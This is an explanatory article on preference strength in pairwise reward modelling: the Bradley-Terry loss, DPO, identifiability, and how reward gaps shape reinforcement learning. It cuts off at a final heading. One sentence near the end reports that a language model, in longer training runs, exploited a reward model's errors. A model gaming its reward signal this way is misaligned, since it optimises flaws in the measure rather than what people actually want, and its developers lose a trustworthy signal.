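# Preference strength in pairwise reward modelling

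## How does a reward model learn from pairs of answers?

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number, the reward, which should be higher the better people would find the answer. AI developers use reward models mainly in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a stage of training in which a language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely. RLHF became widely known through ChatGPT. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) treats it as one of several kinds of training that turn a raw language model into an assistant, alongside imitation of example answers and reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable results.

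Developers usually build a reward model by adding one small linear layer to an existing language model. This layer converts the model's internal representation of the end of the text into a single number. The training data is the difficult part, because nobody has a formula for a good answer to a request for advice. Developers therefore have to base the numbers on human judgements, or on those of another AI system standing in for people.

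### Why annotators compare

Lambert describes training on comparisons as the common practice. The annotator reads two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one. The network could instead be trained to reproduce grades that annotators give each answer, say from 1 to 5, and some projects do collect grades.

The usual reason for collecting comparisons instead of grades is that each annotator grades on a private scale. One annotator's 4 may be another's 3, and the same annotator may grow stricter over an afternoon. Annotators can compare two answers without agreeing on what a 4 means. *SumRecom* (2024), a paper on personalised summaries, adds that comparing puts less cognitive load on the judge and so produces less noise. The case for comparisons has less support than its popularity might suggest. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020), an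 influential early application of RLHF at OpenAI, justifies its choice of comparisons over graded scores with a footnote to earlier work. Another common argument is that people can tell a good answer from a bad one more easily than they can write a good one. This is plausible, but it favours judging over writing and gives no reason to prefer comparisons to grades, since both are judgements.

Stiennon and colleagues trained a model to summarise Reddit posts. For each post they gathered summaries from several sources, including the model in training, its starting version and the post's author. They showed labellers two summaries at a time and asked which was better. The dataset they released holds 64,832 such comparisons. Each comparison yields a preference pair, which is two answers to the same prompt, with the preferred one labelled "chosen" and the other "rejected". These labels are relative,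 and Lambert points out that a pair can still be useful for training when both answers are correct or both are wrong.

Comparisons are noisy too. Stiennon and colleagues trained their labellers carefully and kept in close contact with them, but the labellers agreed with the researchers on only 77% of a subset of comparisons. The researchers agreed with one another 73% of the time. If a second competent judge would reverse about one verdict in four, people training a reward model cannot treat each verdict as a fact about which answer is better, and they need a theory of how the answers' qualities lead to choices that are sometimes wrong.

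### The Bradley-Terry model

The standard theory is much older than language models. Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published it in 1952 as a method for analysing paired comparisons, and the mathematician Ernst Zermelo had already studied the same model in the 1920s in work on tournament results. It assigns every item a positive number w, its worth, and sets the probability that A beats B equal to A's share of their combined worth:

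P(A beats B) = w(A) / (w(A) + w(B))

A neural network can more conveniently output a number of any sign, so one writes the worth as w = exp(r), where r is the reward. Dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by exp(r(A)) gives

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B)))) = σ(r(A) − r(B))

Here σ is the logistic function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)), an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1 and passes through 0.5 at z = 0. Two answers with equal rewards each win half the time. If A's reward is higher by 1, A wins 73% of the time, and if it is higher by 3, A wins 95% of the time. The odds that A beats B are exp(r(A) − r(B)) to one. The Elo system for chess ratings uses the same formula with different units, and a reward difference of 1 corresponds to about 174 Elo points.

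The model is restrictive because it gives each answer a single number, so the differences between answers must add up. If A beats B 73% of the time and B beats C 73% of the time, each difference is 1, so the difference between A and C is 2 and A must beat C 88% of the time. The model cannot represent circular preferences, where A is preferred to B, B to C and C to A. Real annotators may not be this consistent, but Lambert calls the model a useful approximation that often works well in RLHF.

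### From the model to the loss

In sport, an analyst uses the Bradley-Terry model to infer the strengths of a fixed list of teams. A reward model has to score answers that nobody has compared before, so training adjusts the parameters of a network that computes r from the text. Training uses maximum likelihood, which means choosing the parameter values that make the annotators' recorded choices most probable.

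For one preference pair, let the reward gap Δ be the reward of the chosen answer minus the reward of the rejected one, as the network currently scores them. The model gives the recorded choice probability σ(Δ). If the judgements are independent, the probability of the whole dataset of N pairs is the product

σ(Δ₁) × σ(Δ₂) × … × σ(Δ_N)

Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum without moving its maximum, and a minus sign turns the maximisation into the minimisation that training software expects. Each pair then contributes

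−log σ(Δ) = log(1 + exp(−Δ))

This is the Bradley-Terry loss, or plain loss. The annotator's choice only determines which reward comes first in the subtraction, so the loss does not account for how much better the chosen answer was.

What the loss does during training depends on its slope, because each training step moves the parameters in proportion to it. The derivative of σ is σ(1 − σ), so the derivative of −log σ(Δ) with respect to the gap is −σ(Δ)(1 − σ(Δ))/σ(Δ), which simplifies to

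slope = −(1 − σ(Δ))

The slope is negative everywhere, so widening the gap always lowers the loss. The size of the slope is the probability the model currently assigns to the rejected answer being the preferred one.

| Reward gap Δ | Probability of the recorded choice, σ(Δ) | Loss | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 0.047 | 3.049 | −0.953 |
| −1 | 0.269 | 1.313 | −0.731 |
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.693 | −0.500 |
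| 1 | 0.731 | 0.313 | −0.269 |
| 3 | 0.953 | 0.049 | −0.047 |

An untrained reward model has gaps near zero, so every pair starts with a slope of about −0.5. Each step raises the reward of the chosen answer and lowers that of the rejected one. Once the gap on a pair reaches 3, that pair has less than a tenth of its original influence, and the pairs that the model still ranks wrongly dominate the update. The influence never reaches zero, so on a pair with a single verdict, training can keep lowering the loss by widening the gap without limit, which is one way a model can overfit. Lambert reports that the most common practice is to train on the data only once.

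### Only differences count

The loss depends only on the gap between the two rewards, so adding the same constant to both doesn't change it. A network that scores two answers at 2 and 1 has the same loss as one that scores them at 102 and 101. The constant can differ from prompt to prompt. If r′(x, y) = r(x, y) + c(x), where x is the prompt, y the answer and c any function of the prompt alone, then r′(x, A) − r′(x, B) = r(x, A) − r(x, B), and every modelled probability stays the same.

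A single reward therefore has no meaning by itself. If one answer about cooking scores 5 and another about tenancy law scores 3, the plain loss gives no reason to call the first one better. Developers often fix the zero point by convention. Stiennon and colleagues shifted their finished model's outputs so that the human-written reference summaries averaged 0. This makes the numbers easier to read, but it shifts every score in the dataset by the same constant, so the offsets between posts stay as training left them.

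Multiplying every reward by the same factor changes the modelled probabilities. Doubling the rewards, for example, widens a gap of 1 to 2, which raises the modelled probability that the higher-reward answer is preferred from 0.73 to 0.88. The data therefore constrain the scale of the rewards.

### Putting the reward to use

Best-of-n selection is the simplest use of a reward model. The language model writes n answers to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and the user receives the one with the highest score. The language model stays unchanged. Only the order of the scores matters, so the system returns the same answer whether the winner leads by 0.01 or by 10.

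Reinforcement learning changes the language model. The aim is a high average reward, but with a penalty for moving away from the starting model. If π₀(y|x) is the probability that the starting model gives answer y to prompt x, and π(y|x) is the corresponding probability under the model in training, the algorithm tries to maximise the average, over the answers that the new model produces, of

r(x, y) − β log( π(y|x) / π₀(y|x) )

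The average of the logarithm is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another, and β sets how heavily the model is penalised for that divergence. Stiennon and colleagues say the penalty discourages the model from collapsing onto a single kind of output and keeps its outputs close to those on which the reward model was trained, where the scores are somewhat reliable. In their experiments, human judges preferred the summaries of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained in this way to the reference summaries 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model ten times as large that had only learned to imitate human summaries.

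The penalised problem has an exact solution, and its form shows what reward gaps do. The quantity above equals −β log( π(y|x) / (π₀(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/β)) ). Dividing π₀(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/β) by its sum over all answers, Z(x), makes it a proper probability distribution. Call that distribution π*. The objective then becomes −β times the KL divergence between π and π*, plus a term, β log Z(x), that π cannot affect. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions coincide, so the best possible model is

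π*(y|x) = π₀(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

For two answers A and B to the same prompt, Z(x) cancels:

π*(A|x) / π*(B|x) = ( π₀(A|x) / π₀(B|x) ) × exp(Δ/β)

where Δ is now r(x, A) − r(x, B). The starting odds of the two answers get multiplied by exp(Δ/β). With β = 1 the factor is exactly the Bradley-Terry odds that an annotator prefers A. Smaller values of β exaggerate the gap. At β = 0.5 a gap of 1 multiplies the odds by about 7 and a gap of 3 by about 400, and at β = 0.1 a gap of 1 is enough for a factor of 22,000. Training in practice only approximates this optimum, but the direction is clear: under reinforcement learning the size of a gap matters, and an error in the size feeds exponentially into the model's behaviour. A constant added to all rewards for one prompt, by contrast, drops out here as it did in the loss. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*,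 state both invariances as lemmas.

The same paper also removes the need for a separate reward model. Rearranging the formula for π* to isolate the reward gives r(x, y) = β log( π*(y|x) / π₀(y|x) ) + β log Z(x). The last term depends only on the prompt, so it cancels in the gap between two answers' rewards, and a language model's own log-probability ratios can serve as rewards. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) puts these rewards into the plain loss, so Δ becomes β log( π(chosen|x) / π₀(chosen|x) ) − β log( π(rejected|x) / π₀(rejected|x) ). Ordinary gradient descent on −log σ(Δ) then trains the language model directly on the preference pairs, without sampling new answers. Each pair's update keeps the plain loss's weight of 1 − σ(Δ), multiplied by β, so DPO handles a trivial or an emphatic preference as the plain loss does. When Rafailov and colleagues tried a naive version without that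 weighting, they found that the language model could degenerate.

RewardBench, a public benchmark for reward models, and similar tests measure accuracy as the share of held-out preference pairs in which the model gives the chosen answer the higher reward. A pair counts as correct if the reward difference Δ is above zero, however small or large it is.

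## In what sense does the Bradley-Terry loss treat all comparisons alike?

For each preference pair, the plain Bradley-Terry loss depends only on the current reward gap Δ, the chosen answer's reward minus the rejected answer's. Two pairs with the same gap therefore have the same loss, log(1 + exp(−Δ)), and the same slope, −(1 − σ(Δ)), whether the annotator preferred the chosen answer slightly or strongly. The same holds for DPO, where Δ is the gap in implicit reward.

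The loss gives different weights to pairs with different reward gaps. Suppose the annotator had a slight preference in one pair, which the model currently ranks wrongly with a gap of −1, and a strong preference in another, which it ranks correctly with a gap of 1. The slopes of the loss are −0.73 and −0.27, so the first pair has 2.7 times the influence of the second. These weights depend on the probabilities that the model already assigns to the recorded choices, and the loss has no separate term for how strongly the annotator felt.

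Two comparisons with the same loss slope with respect to the reward gap can still change the network by different amounts, because the parameter update also depends on how sensitive the gap is to each parameter. Two answers that differ by one comma have nearly the same internal representation, so most parameter changes have little effect on their gap. The gap between two unrelated answers is usually more sensitive. This variation comes from the texts and the network, and doesn't depend on how strongly the annotator preferred one answer.

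### One bit per pair, and one curve for all pairs

Critics of the plain loss often treat two separate complaints as one. One complaint is about the data. A label that names the better of two answers carries at most one bit of information. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, gives the example of a medical question with one cautious answer and one shorter answer that omits a critical caveat. The label shows that the rater preferred the cautious answer, but not how much the rater valued caution or brevity.

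The other complaint concerns the model. Let p be the choice probability, meaning the share of judgements, over annotators or repetitions, that favour one answer of a pair. The Bradley-Terry model sets p = σ(Δ), or equivalently

log(p / (1 − p)) = Δ

and it uses this same curve for every pair. Hong, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Preference Scaling for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, raise both complaints in quick succession to motivate their adaptive loss, which gives each pair its own scale. They observe that labels rank answers without quantifying the strength of the preference, and then object that the fixed link between log-odds and reward gap makes the reward function too inflexible.

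These problems need different remedies. Collecting a thousand votes on every pair would supply the missing information but wouldn't change the fixed curve, and a more flexible curve wouldn't add any information to the labels.

The fixed curve is a restriction only across pairs. For a single pair, it can fit any choice probability strictly between 0 and 1, because each probability corresponds to exactly one gap. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) gives one set of assumptions that leads to the formula. Each answer has a fixed true utility, and each annotator perceives that utility with a private bias and picks whichever answer looks better. The difference between the biases on the two answers follows the standard logistic distribution for every prompt and every pair.

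The last assumption is strong. Suppose the answers in each of two pairs differ in true value by 1. One pair answers a factual question, where judgements vary little and the noise has a scale of 0.5. The other pair consists of two poems, where the noise has a scale of 2. Annotators will favour the better factual answer with probability σ(1/0.5) = 0.88 and the better poem with probability σ(1/2) = 0.62. A Bradley-Terry model that fits these probabilities perfectly has reward gaps of 2 and 0.5, even though the differences in true value are equal. The model recovers each pair's difference in value divided by that pair's noise scale.

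### What many votes reveal

The plain loss does better than the one-bit complaint suggests when annotators judge the same pair repeatedly. Suppose a share p of them prefer A to B, and let Δ now be the reward of A minus the reward of B. A vote for A contributes −log σ(Δ), and a vote for B contributes −log σ(−Δ), which equals −log(1 − σ(Δ)). The average loss per vote is

−p log σ(Δ) − (1 − p) log(1 − σ(Δ))

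Its derivative with respect to Δ is −p(1 − σ(Δ)) + (1 − p)σ(Δ), which simplifies to σ(Δ) − p. The loss is therefore lowest where σ(Δ) = p, at

Δ = log(p / (1 − p))

If 9 votes in 10 favour A, the loss is lowest when A's reward exceeds B's by log 9 = 2.20. If 6 in 10 do, the best gap is log 1.5 = 0.41. These gaps are finite because some votes favour B. At a gap of 2.20, each of the nine votes for A pushes the gap up with a force of 0.1, and the single vote for B pushes it down with a force of 0.9, so they balance. More generally, training adjusts the model's win probabilities until they match the human win rates in the dataset (*The Principles of Diffusion Models*, 2025).

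So the plain loss does recover a kind of strength without strength labels, but it needs a lot of votes. The standard error of a gap estimated from n votes is roughly 1/√(n p(1 − p)). With ten votes per pair, the gaps in the example are 2.20 ± 1.05 and 0.41 ± 0.65, which is too imprecise to establish that one preference is stronger than the other. With a hundred votes per pair, the errors fall to 0.33 and 0.20, which is precise enough to show a clear difference.

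### One label per pair

Some applications have many comparisons per player. On Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote between answers from competing language models, each model is one player. Sun and colleagues report 1.7 million comparisons among 130 models, or more than 26,000 for each model. In a reward-modelling dataset, the players are individual answers, and each typically appears in only one comparison. N answers then come with N/2 comparisons, but estimating N separate scores takes at least on the order of N log N comparisons.

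A pair with one vote or ten unanimous votes has an observed share of 1. Because log(p/(1 − p)) grows without limit as p approaches 1, no finite gap minimises the loss in either case.

Regularisation can make the gap finite. In *Generalized Bradley-Terry Models for Score Estimation from Paired Comparisons*, Fageot, Farhadkhani and colleagues (2023) assume in advance that scores follow a bell curve around zero. They prove that a unique best estimate then exists and that one new comparison can move the scores only by a bounded amount. For two answers with one comparison between them, and a variance of 1 for each score, the best gap solves 1 − σ(Δ) = Δ/2, which gives about 0.67. This gap is the same for every such pair, whether the preference is slight or strong, so the assumption adds no information about strength.

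Information about strength has to come from other pairs, and a network can use it because it computes rewards from text instead of storing a separate score for each answer. Suppose a thousand different pairs have one label each, the main difference within each pair is that one answer cites a source, and annotators chose that answer in 900 of them. If the network represents this difference as a single feature with weight w, and cannot tell the pairs apart in other ways, the total loss is the same function of w as for a thousand votes on one pair. The best weight is log 9 = 2.20. If another thousand pairs differ in whether the answer opens with a greeting, and 600 labels favour the greeting, its best weight is 0.41. The weights therefore reflect that sources affect the annotators' choices more than greetings do, even though each pair was judged only once.

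Statisticians have long used this device to rate teams from their characteristics, and Sun and colleagues extend the theory to neural networks. They prove that, given enough comparisons, a network's reward gaps converge to the true ones. The proof assumes that the true reward is a sufficiently smooth function of the text's numerical representation, that training comes close enough to the lowest possible loss, and that the choices follow the Bradley-Terry model. Their error bound contains the factor 1/(p(1 − p)), where p is the true choice probability, which makes large gaps hard to estimate. If p is 0.6, an error of half a percentage point either way puts the gap between 0.38 and 0.43. If p is 0.99, the same error puts the gap between 4.2 and 5.3.

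Some experimental evidence also supports the defence. In *ResponseRank*, Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025) generated artificial items with known utilities, simulated people choosing between them, and trained a small network on the choices. They then correlated the sizes of the true and predicted utility differences, so 0 would mean the network had learned nothing about strength. With the plain loss, the correlation was clearly above 0 in all their settings. However, a small network learning a tidy artificial utility is a favourable case, and Kaufmann and colleagues warn that strength learned indirectly can be weak and noisy.

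The method depends on the network treating the right pairs as similar. A large language model can distinguish almost any pair from any other, so with enough passes over the data it can memorise individual labels and widen each pair's reward gap separately. The training data must also include comparisons that connect the things the network scores. Kaufmann and colleagues describe a dataset that compares poems only with poems and code only with code, so nothing in it ties the rewards of poems to those of code.

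### Why the sizes of gaps rest on the noise

So far, we have inferred preference strength from disagreement in the votes. If annotators never erred and never differed, the answer with the higher utility would win every vote, and every choice probability would be 0 or 1. Rewards of 1, 2 and 3 for three answers would then explain the votes as well as rewards of 1, 2 and 100. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) gives the example of a choice between a safe action worth 0 and a gamble with equal chances of winning a prize and losing 10. Error-free comparisons of the outcomes show only that winning is better than 0 and that 0 is better than losing. These comparisons would be the same for a prize of 1 and a prize of 100, although only the larger prize makes the gamble worth taking.

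Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, study the general question of which reward functions would produce identical data. Noiseless comparisons reveal only the order of the rewards (ordinal information), while comparisons with Bradley-Terry noise also reveal the sizes of the differences between them (cardinal information). They reveal these sizes only because the noise depends on the size of the difference. If annotators picked the worse answer 10% of the time however large the difference was, their choices would again reveal only the order.

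Whitfill and Slocum (2025) prove in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* that no algorithm trained only on ordinal comparisons can always find the language model that a user would most prefer. This is a noise-free result, because the theorem's dataset records without error which answer of each pair the user prefers. It therefore doesn't rule out that the pattern of errors in real choices could reveal how strong the preferences are. Whitfill and Slocum argue against that possibility separately.

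When the reward has a simple form, the order of responses can reveal information about the relative sizes of the reward gaps between them. Suppose the reward is a weighted sum of correct facts and polite phrases, and an annotator always prefers one extra fact to two extra polite phrases but not to four. A fact must be worth between two and four polite phrases, and further trade-offs would narrow the range. That ratio determines the relative sizes of all gaps, leaving only the overall scale unknown. This probably explains why the plain loss recovered some information about preference strength in Kaufmann and colleagues' simulation even when they removed all errors from the choices.

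Real choices contain errors. Stiennon and colleagues' labellers agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, and *Eliciting Von Neumann-Morgenstern utility from discrete choices with response error* (2026) cites an average consistency of about 75–85% when people face the same risky choice again. But converting error rates into gaps requires an assumption about how the errors are distributed. The main alternative to the logistic distribution is the Gaussian, which Louis Thurstone used in a model of comparisons in 1927. Sun and colleagues attribute the preference for the logistic form to a better empirical fit and mathematical convenience. Taking the gap for a 60% majority as the unit, the following table converts the same choice probabilities into gaps under the logistic, the Gaussian and the Cauchy, which produces extreme values far more often than the other two.

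| Choice probability | Gap with logistic noise | Gap with Gaussian noise | Gap with Cauchy noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 90% | 5.4 | 5.1 | 9.5 |
| 99% | 11.3 | 9.2 | 97.9 |

The logistic and Gaussian curves almost agree for moderate majorities, but as majorities become more lopsided, the inferred gap between two answers depends increasingly on which curve is assumed. Votes could in principle show which curve is right, because the gap between the first and third answers in a chain must equal the sum of the two gaps along it. But if the first answer beats the second with 73% of votes, and the second beats the third by the same majority, the logistic model predicts that the first will beat the third with 88%, and the Gaussian predicts 89%. Distinguishing these predictions would take thousands of votes on each pair, and reward-modelling datasets usually have one vote per pair.

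More votes on each pair would not show how much better one answer is if the noise scale differs from pair to pair. *Learning Correlated Reward Models* (2025) assumes Gaussian utilities that can be correlated, so that two answers containing the same joke gain or lose favour together depending on who is judging. When two utilities move together, the difference between them varies less, and the choice becomes more predictable at the same average difference. The votes on a pair then determine only the ratio of the average difference to its standard deviation. The paper proves that, with three or more answers, infinitely many combinations of averages and correlations produce the same pairwise choice probabilities. Learning the correlations requires people to pick the best of three. This complicates Hong and colleagues' objection to a single curve, because a scale for each pair may be more realistic,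 but binary choices alone cannot separate a large difference in value from a small amount of noise.

### Noticing a difference and caring about it

Even with unlimited votes and a correct noise model, the Bradley-Terry gap would not measure how much a difference matters. Suppose 99% of people prefer a text without a typo to the same text with one. The model assigns this preference a gap of log 99, or about 4.6. Whitfill and Slocum compare this case with a choice between accurate health information and dangerously wrong medical advice, which can produce the same near-unanimous vote and therefore the same gap. Choice probability measures how reliably people notice a difference and agree on its direction. Fixing the typo is worth little, but people's judgments about it contain almost no noise, so the ratio of value to noise is large.

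The gap can also be small when a great deal is at stake. If two answers recommend different doses of a drug and only one dose is safe, lay readers may split evenly because they cannot tell which, and the gap is then 0.

Whitfill and Slocum also tested the Bradley-Terry assumption on data. They asked five labellers how much they would pay for the improvement from one answer to another, across more than 25,000 pairs. The stated amounts clustered more tightly around the centre and had thinner tails than a logistic distribution, which Whitfill and Slocum count as evidence against the model. The inference is weak, because the Bradley-Terry model assumes logistic noise in judgements of a given pair. It does not specify how differences in value are distributed over a dataset, which depends on the pairs it includes.

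In a second, more relevant check, a model trained on the payments predicted held-out payments with a mean squared error 56% lower than that of a model trained only on choices. This suggests that reward gaps learned from choices are a poor guide to what people say an improvement is worth. Part of the difference in error may come from units, though, because the choices contain no information about the scale of the payments.

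"Preference strength" can thus mean a choice probability or a difference in value, and people also use it for an annotator's confidence in the verdict. The difference in value is what "how much better" ordinarily means, and someone needs to know it to weigh an improvement on one prompt against a loss on another. Confidence is specific to one person on one occasion. The three are easy to confuse because they often rise and fall together, but they don't always, as these hypothetical cases show.

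| Pair | Choice probability | Difference in value | Annotator's confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same text with and without a typo | about 99% | small | high |
| Accurate and obviously dangerous medical advice | about 99% | large | high |
| A safe and an unsafe drug dose, judged by lay readers | about 50% | large | low |
| Two close paraphrases | about 50% | almost none | low |
| Two answers on a matter that divides people | about 50% | large for each person, in opposite directions | high |

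A reward model trained on anonymous votes cannot distinguish the last three rows by their choice probabilities. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026) proves more generally that anonymous binary choices identify the overall balance of preference but cannot show whether an even split comes from lasting differences between people or from indifferent people forced to choose. The paper concludes that a system that has to tell these apart needs richer responses than forced choices.

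## When does ignoring preference strength do harm?

Missing information about preference strength does harm only if the use of the rewards depends on it. Skalse and colleagues turn this into a test. If all the reward functions that fit the data equally well lead to the same result in the intended use, the data are sufficient for that use, even if they don't determine which of those functions is correct.

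Best-of-n selection doesn't need preference strength, because it uses only the order of the scores. *Whether or Where?* (2026), a paper on the method, derives its results from the ranking alone. Sun and colleagues likewise argue that a reward model used to choose among outputs only has to rank them correctly. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, add that a reward model that ranks every pair correctly is always optimal for best-of-n.

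Real reward models misrank some pairs, and these errors do more harm when the two answers differ more in value. Suppose two models each misrank 10% of pairs, and the answers in those pairs differ in value by 0.1 for the first model and by 5 for the second. When used to pick the better of two answers, the first model loses an average of 0.01 in value per choice and the second loses 0.5, although their accuracy is the same.

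### Choices with uncertain outcomes

Kaufmann and colleagues give the example of an AI system choosing between an action that is usually good but occasionally catastrophic and one that is consistently mediocre. Suppose the good outcome is worth 1, the mediocre one 0 and the catastrophe −d, and the risky action ends in catastrophe 5% of the time. Its average value is 0.95 − 0.05d, which is above 0 only if d is less than 19. As with the gamble in the previous section, we cannot tell from the order of the outcomes whether d is less than 19.

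Asking annotators to compare the actions instead of the outcomes helps only if they take the odds into account. If each annotator sees one outcome of the risky action, 95% of them will prefer it to the mediocre one, whatever the value of d. For a reward model that scores the action without seeing how it turned out, the plain loss is then lowest at a gap of log 19 = 2.94 in favour of the risky action. If every action has a certain outcome, the problem disappears, because the best action is the one with the best outcome.

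### Trade-offs across prompts

Suppose a language model can behave in two ways, A and B. A's answers are better by 1 unit of value on 70% of prompts, and B's are better by 5 units on the other 30%. A wins more comparisons, but B produces more value on average, because A's advantage contributes 0.7 × 1 = 0.7 units to the average and B's contributes 0.3 × 5 = 1.5.

The conflict between A and B arises only when the model cannot distinguish the two groups of prompts, or when limited capacity or the KL penalty prevents it from learning to use A on the first group and B on the second.

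Noise in the annotators' choices only partly reduces the harm. With logistic noise of scale 1, annotators choose A 73% of the time in the first group and 0.7% of the time in the second, which gives A 51% of all votes. A reward model that cannot distinguish the groups will still score A higher, because even a preference of 5 units adds at most one vote. A reward model that can distinguish them, and has enough data, will learn the gaps of 1 and 5, and reinforcement learning can then weigh the behaviours correctly. This correction requires the noise to follow the Bradley-Terry model.

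Whitfill and Slocum's impossibility theorem formalises the conflict for comparisons without noise. In their proof, two language models differ on only two prompts, and each model is better on one of them. Two possible users agree about which answer is better on each prompt but disagree about which prompt matters more. Both users produce the same dataset, so any algorithm returns the same language model for both, and one of them would have preferred the other model. The proof needs a restricted set of available models, because both users would choose a third model that combined the better answers.

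Whitfill and Slocum tracked 100 validation examples during a DPO run to show that such conflicts occur in practice. The average loss fell, but 27% of the examples ended with a higher loss than at the start. Trade-offs could explain this, but so could wrong labels, because the loss on wrongly labelled examples should rise as a model improves.

Zhao, Dai and Awasthi (2025), in *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training*, treat a language model as a fixed set of strategies and further training as learning which strategy to use for which query. They assume there are far more queries than the model can tell apart. They prove that, even with unlimited, error-free comparisons, for any training algorithm there is some objective on which the best achievable model has at least on the order of √m times the value of the model the algorithm finds, where m is the number of strategies.

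When ignoring preference strength does harm, it usually undervalues a strategy that does well on every query but is not the best on any of them. This numerical version of the example has three queries that the model cannot distinguish.

| Strategy | Query 1 | Query 2 | Query 3 | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| C | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 2.7 |

A beats C on two queries out of three. Zhao and colleagues treat standard RLHF as equivalent to a voting rule that adds up ranks, and under that rule it selects A. They suggest that backtracking, where a model stops to correct its own reasoning, is a strategy like C. To test this, they chose 50 mathematics and reasoning questions and paired a correct answer that backtracked with a correct answer that did not. Gemini 2.0 Pro, used in place of an annotator, preferred the direct answer in a substantial majority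 of cases. Both answers in every pair were correct, so the test measured the disadvantage of backtracking but left out cases where it corrects a wrong answer.

Zhao and colleagues also show that the kind of noise matters. Suppose the probability of choosing an answer is its value divided by the combined value of the two answers. Values of 0.8 and 0.4 produce the same two-to-one vote as 0.02 and 0.01, so one cannot tell from even unlimited votes which query has more at stake. A few questions about actual values may be enough to fix this, though. They cite a voting rule that needs only on the order of (log m)² such questions to keep the loss within a constant factor.

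### Training on stated values

Whitfill and Slocum tested whether information about preference strength improves these trade-offs. Their method, cardinal DPO (CDPO), trains DPO's reward gap to match the amount a labeller would pay for the improvement, by minimising the squared difference between the two.

The most direct test used two language models that differed on only three prompts. Labellers compared the answers to each prompt, said how much they would pay for each improvement, and then said which model they preferred overall. DPO, which ignores preference strength, and CDPO, which uses it, each adjusted a single number that set the mixture of the two models. Over 401 trials, CDPO gave more weight to the labeller's preferred model in 90% of trials, and DPO did so in 83%. The two methods disagreed in only 48 trials, and in those CDPO was right 92% of the time and DPO 33%.

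Whitfill and Slocum ran a simulation in which an existing reward model supplied the true values for a large dataset of answer pairs. They trained Mistral-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model, either with DPO on which answer in each pair had the higher value or with CDPO on the exact gap between the two values. CDPO reached an average reward 50% higher and did better after 2,000 steps than DPO did after 14,000. Its advantage was concentrated in pairs with medium and large gaps. This is a best case, because the labels had no errors and came from the same reward model that scored the results. CDPO also replaces the logistic loss with a squared one, so the strength information may not account for the whole gain.

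The third experiment used the same training procedure with human labels.

| Measure | DPO | CDPO |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred answer on held-out pairs | 51.1% | 51.6% |
| The same, weighted by stated payment | 52.8% | 56.7% |
| The same, weighted by importance as judged by Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 46.0% | 49.0% |
| Pairs that differ in substance | 44.8% | 47.2% |
| Pairs that differ in style | 66.7% | 55.6% |
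| Wins against GPT-4 on the Arena-Hard benchmark | 3.8% | 5.9% |

As the argument about trade-offs predicts, CDPO gets about as many pairs right as DPO, but more of the important ones and fewer of the stylistic ones. The differences are small, however. Whitfill and Slocum report almost 55% more wins on Arena-Hard, but this is a gain of only 2.1 percentage points, and the model still loses the great majority of its contests.

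### Gap sizes in reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning uses the sizes of reward gaps directly. The best policy, meaning the trained model's distribution over answers, multiplies the starting odds of two answers by exp(Δ/β), where Δ is the reward gap between them and β is the strength of the KL penalty. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025) shows that the same formula links DPO's policy to the fitted rewards when annotators have different preferences.

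Suppose the two answers to one prompt have a true reward gap of 0.5, and the two answers to another have a true reward gap of 4. The reward model was trained only on which answer is better, and it gives both pairs a gap of 2. Let β be 1, and let the starting model choose either answer with equal probability.

| Pair | True gap | Share of better answer, using the true gap | Share of better answer, using a gap of 2 |
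|---|---|---|---|
| Slight preference | 0.5 | 62% | 88% |
| Strong preference | 4 | 98% | 88% |

With equal gaps, the language model gives the much worse answer 12% of the time instead of 2%, and it changes more than necessary on the pair where the choice hardly matters. Training with the true gaps raises the total value over the two prompts by 1.99 relative to the starting model. Training with equal gaps raises it by only 1.71 and causes slightly more KL divergence (0.66 against 0.63).

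Gap sizes also affect how fast the language model learns. Razin and colleagues study reward variance, the variance of the rewards over answers the language model currently produces. It equals half the average squared reward gap between two such answers. If all likely answers have nearly the same reward, the gradient is close to zero, even when the reward model ranks them correctly. Razin and colleagues prove that the time needed to raise the average reward by a fixed amount is at least on the order of the variance to the power −1/3. A thousandfold drop in variance multiplies this lower bound by ten.

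In their main experiment, Razin and colleagues used an existing reward model, ArmoRM, as the ground truth. They trained five reward models on different mixtures of answer pairs and made a sixth by shrinking the gaps between ArmoRM's rewards while keeping its ranking. After rescaling the outputs of all the models, they used each one to train the language model Pythia-2.8B. The sixth model had perfect accuracy and a reward variance of 0.11. The five trained models had variances from 0.31 to 0.63 and ranked the language model's own answers correctly only 59–66% of the time. Training with the perfectly accurate model still raised the true reward significantly more slowly than training with less accurate ones.

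Across seven reward functions, including the ground truth itself, the increase in true reward after one epoch correlated at 0.83 with reward variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the language model's own answers. The correlation with accuracy is negative partly because one of the functions was built to be accurate but slow. An average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, at 0.94. In longer runs with a trained reward model, the true reward levelled off sooner and could fall, as the language model exploited the reward model's errors. Hong and colleagues also report a mismatch between accuracy and the resulting policy in tests of their adaptive loss.

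These results show that the sizes of gaps matter, but not that they should match human preference strength. Large gaps speed up learning whether or not they are accurate, so in the first epochs a trained model could be a better teacher than the ground truth, which had a variance of only 0.26, lower than that of all five trained models.

### Inferring comparisons nobody made

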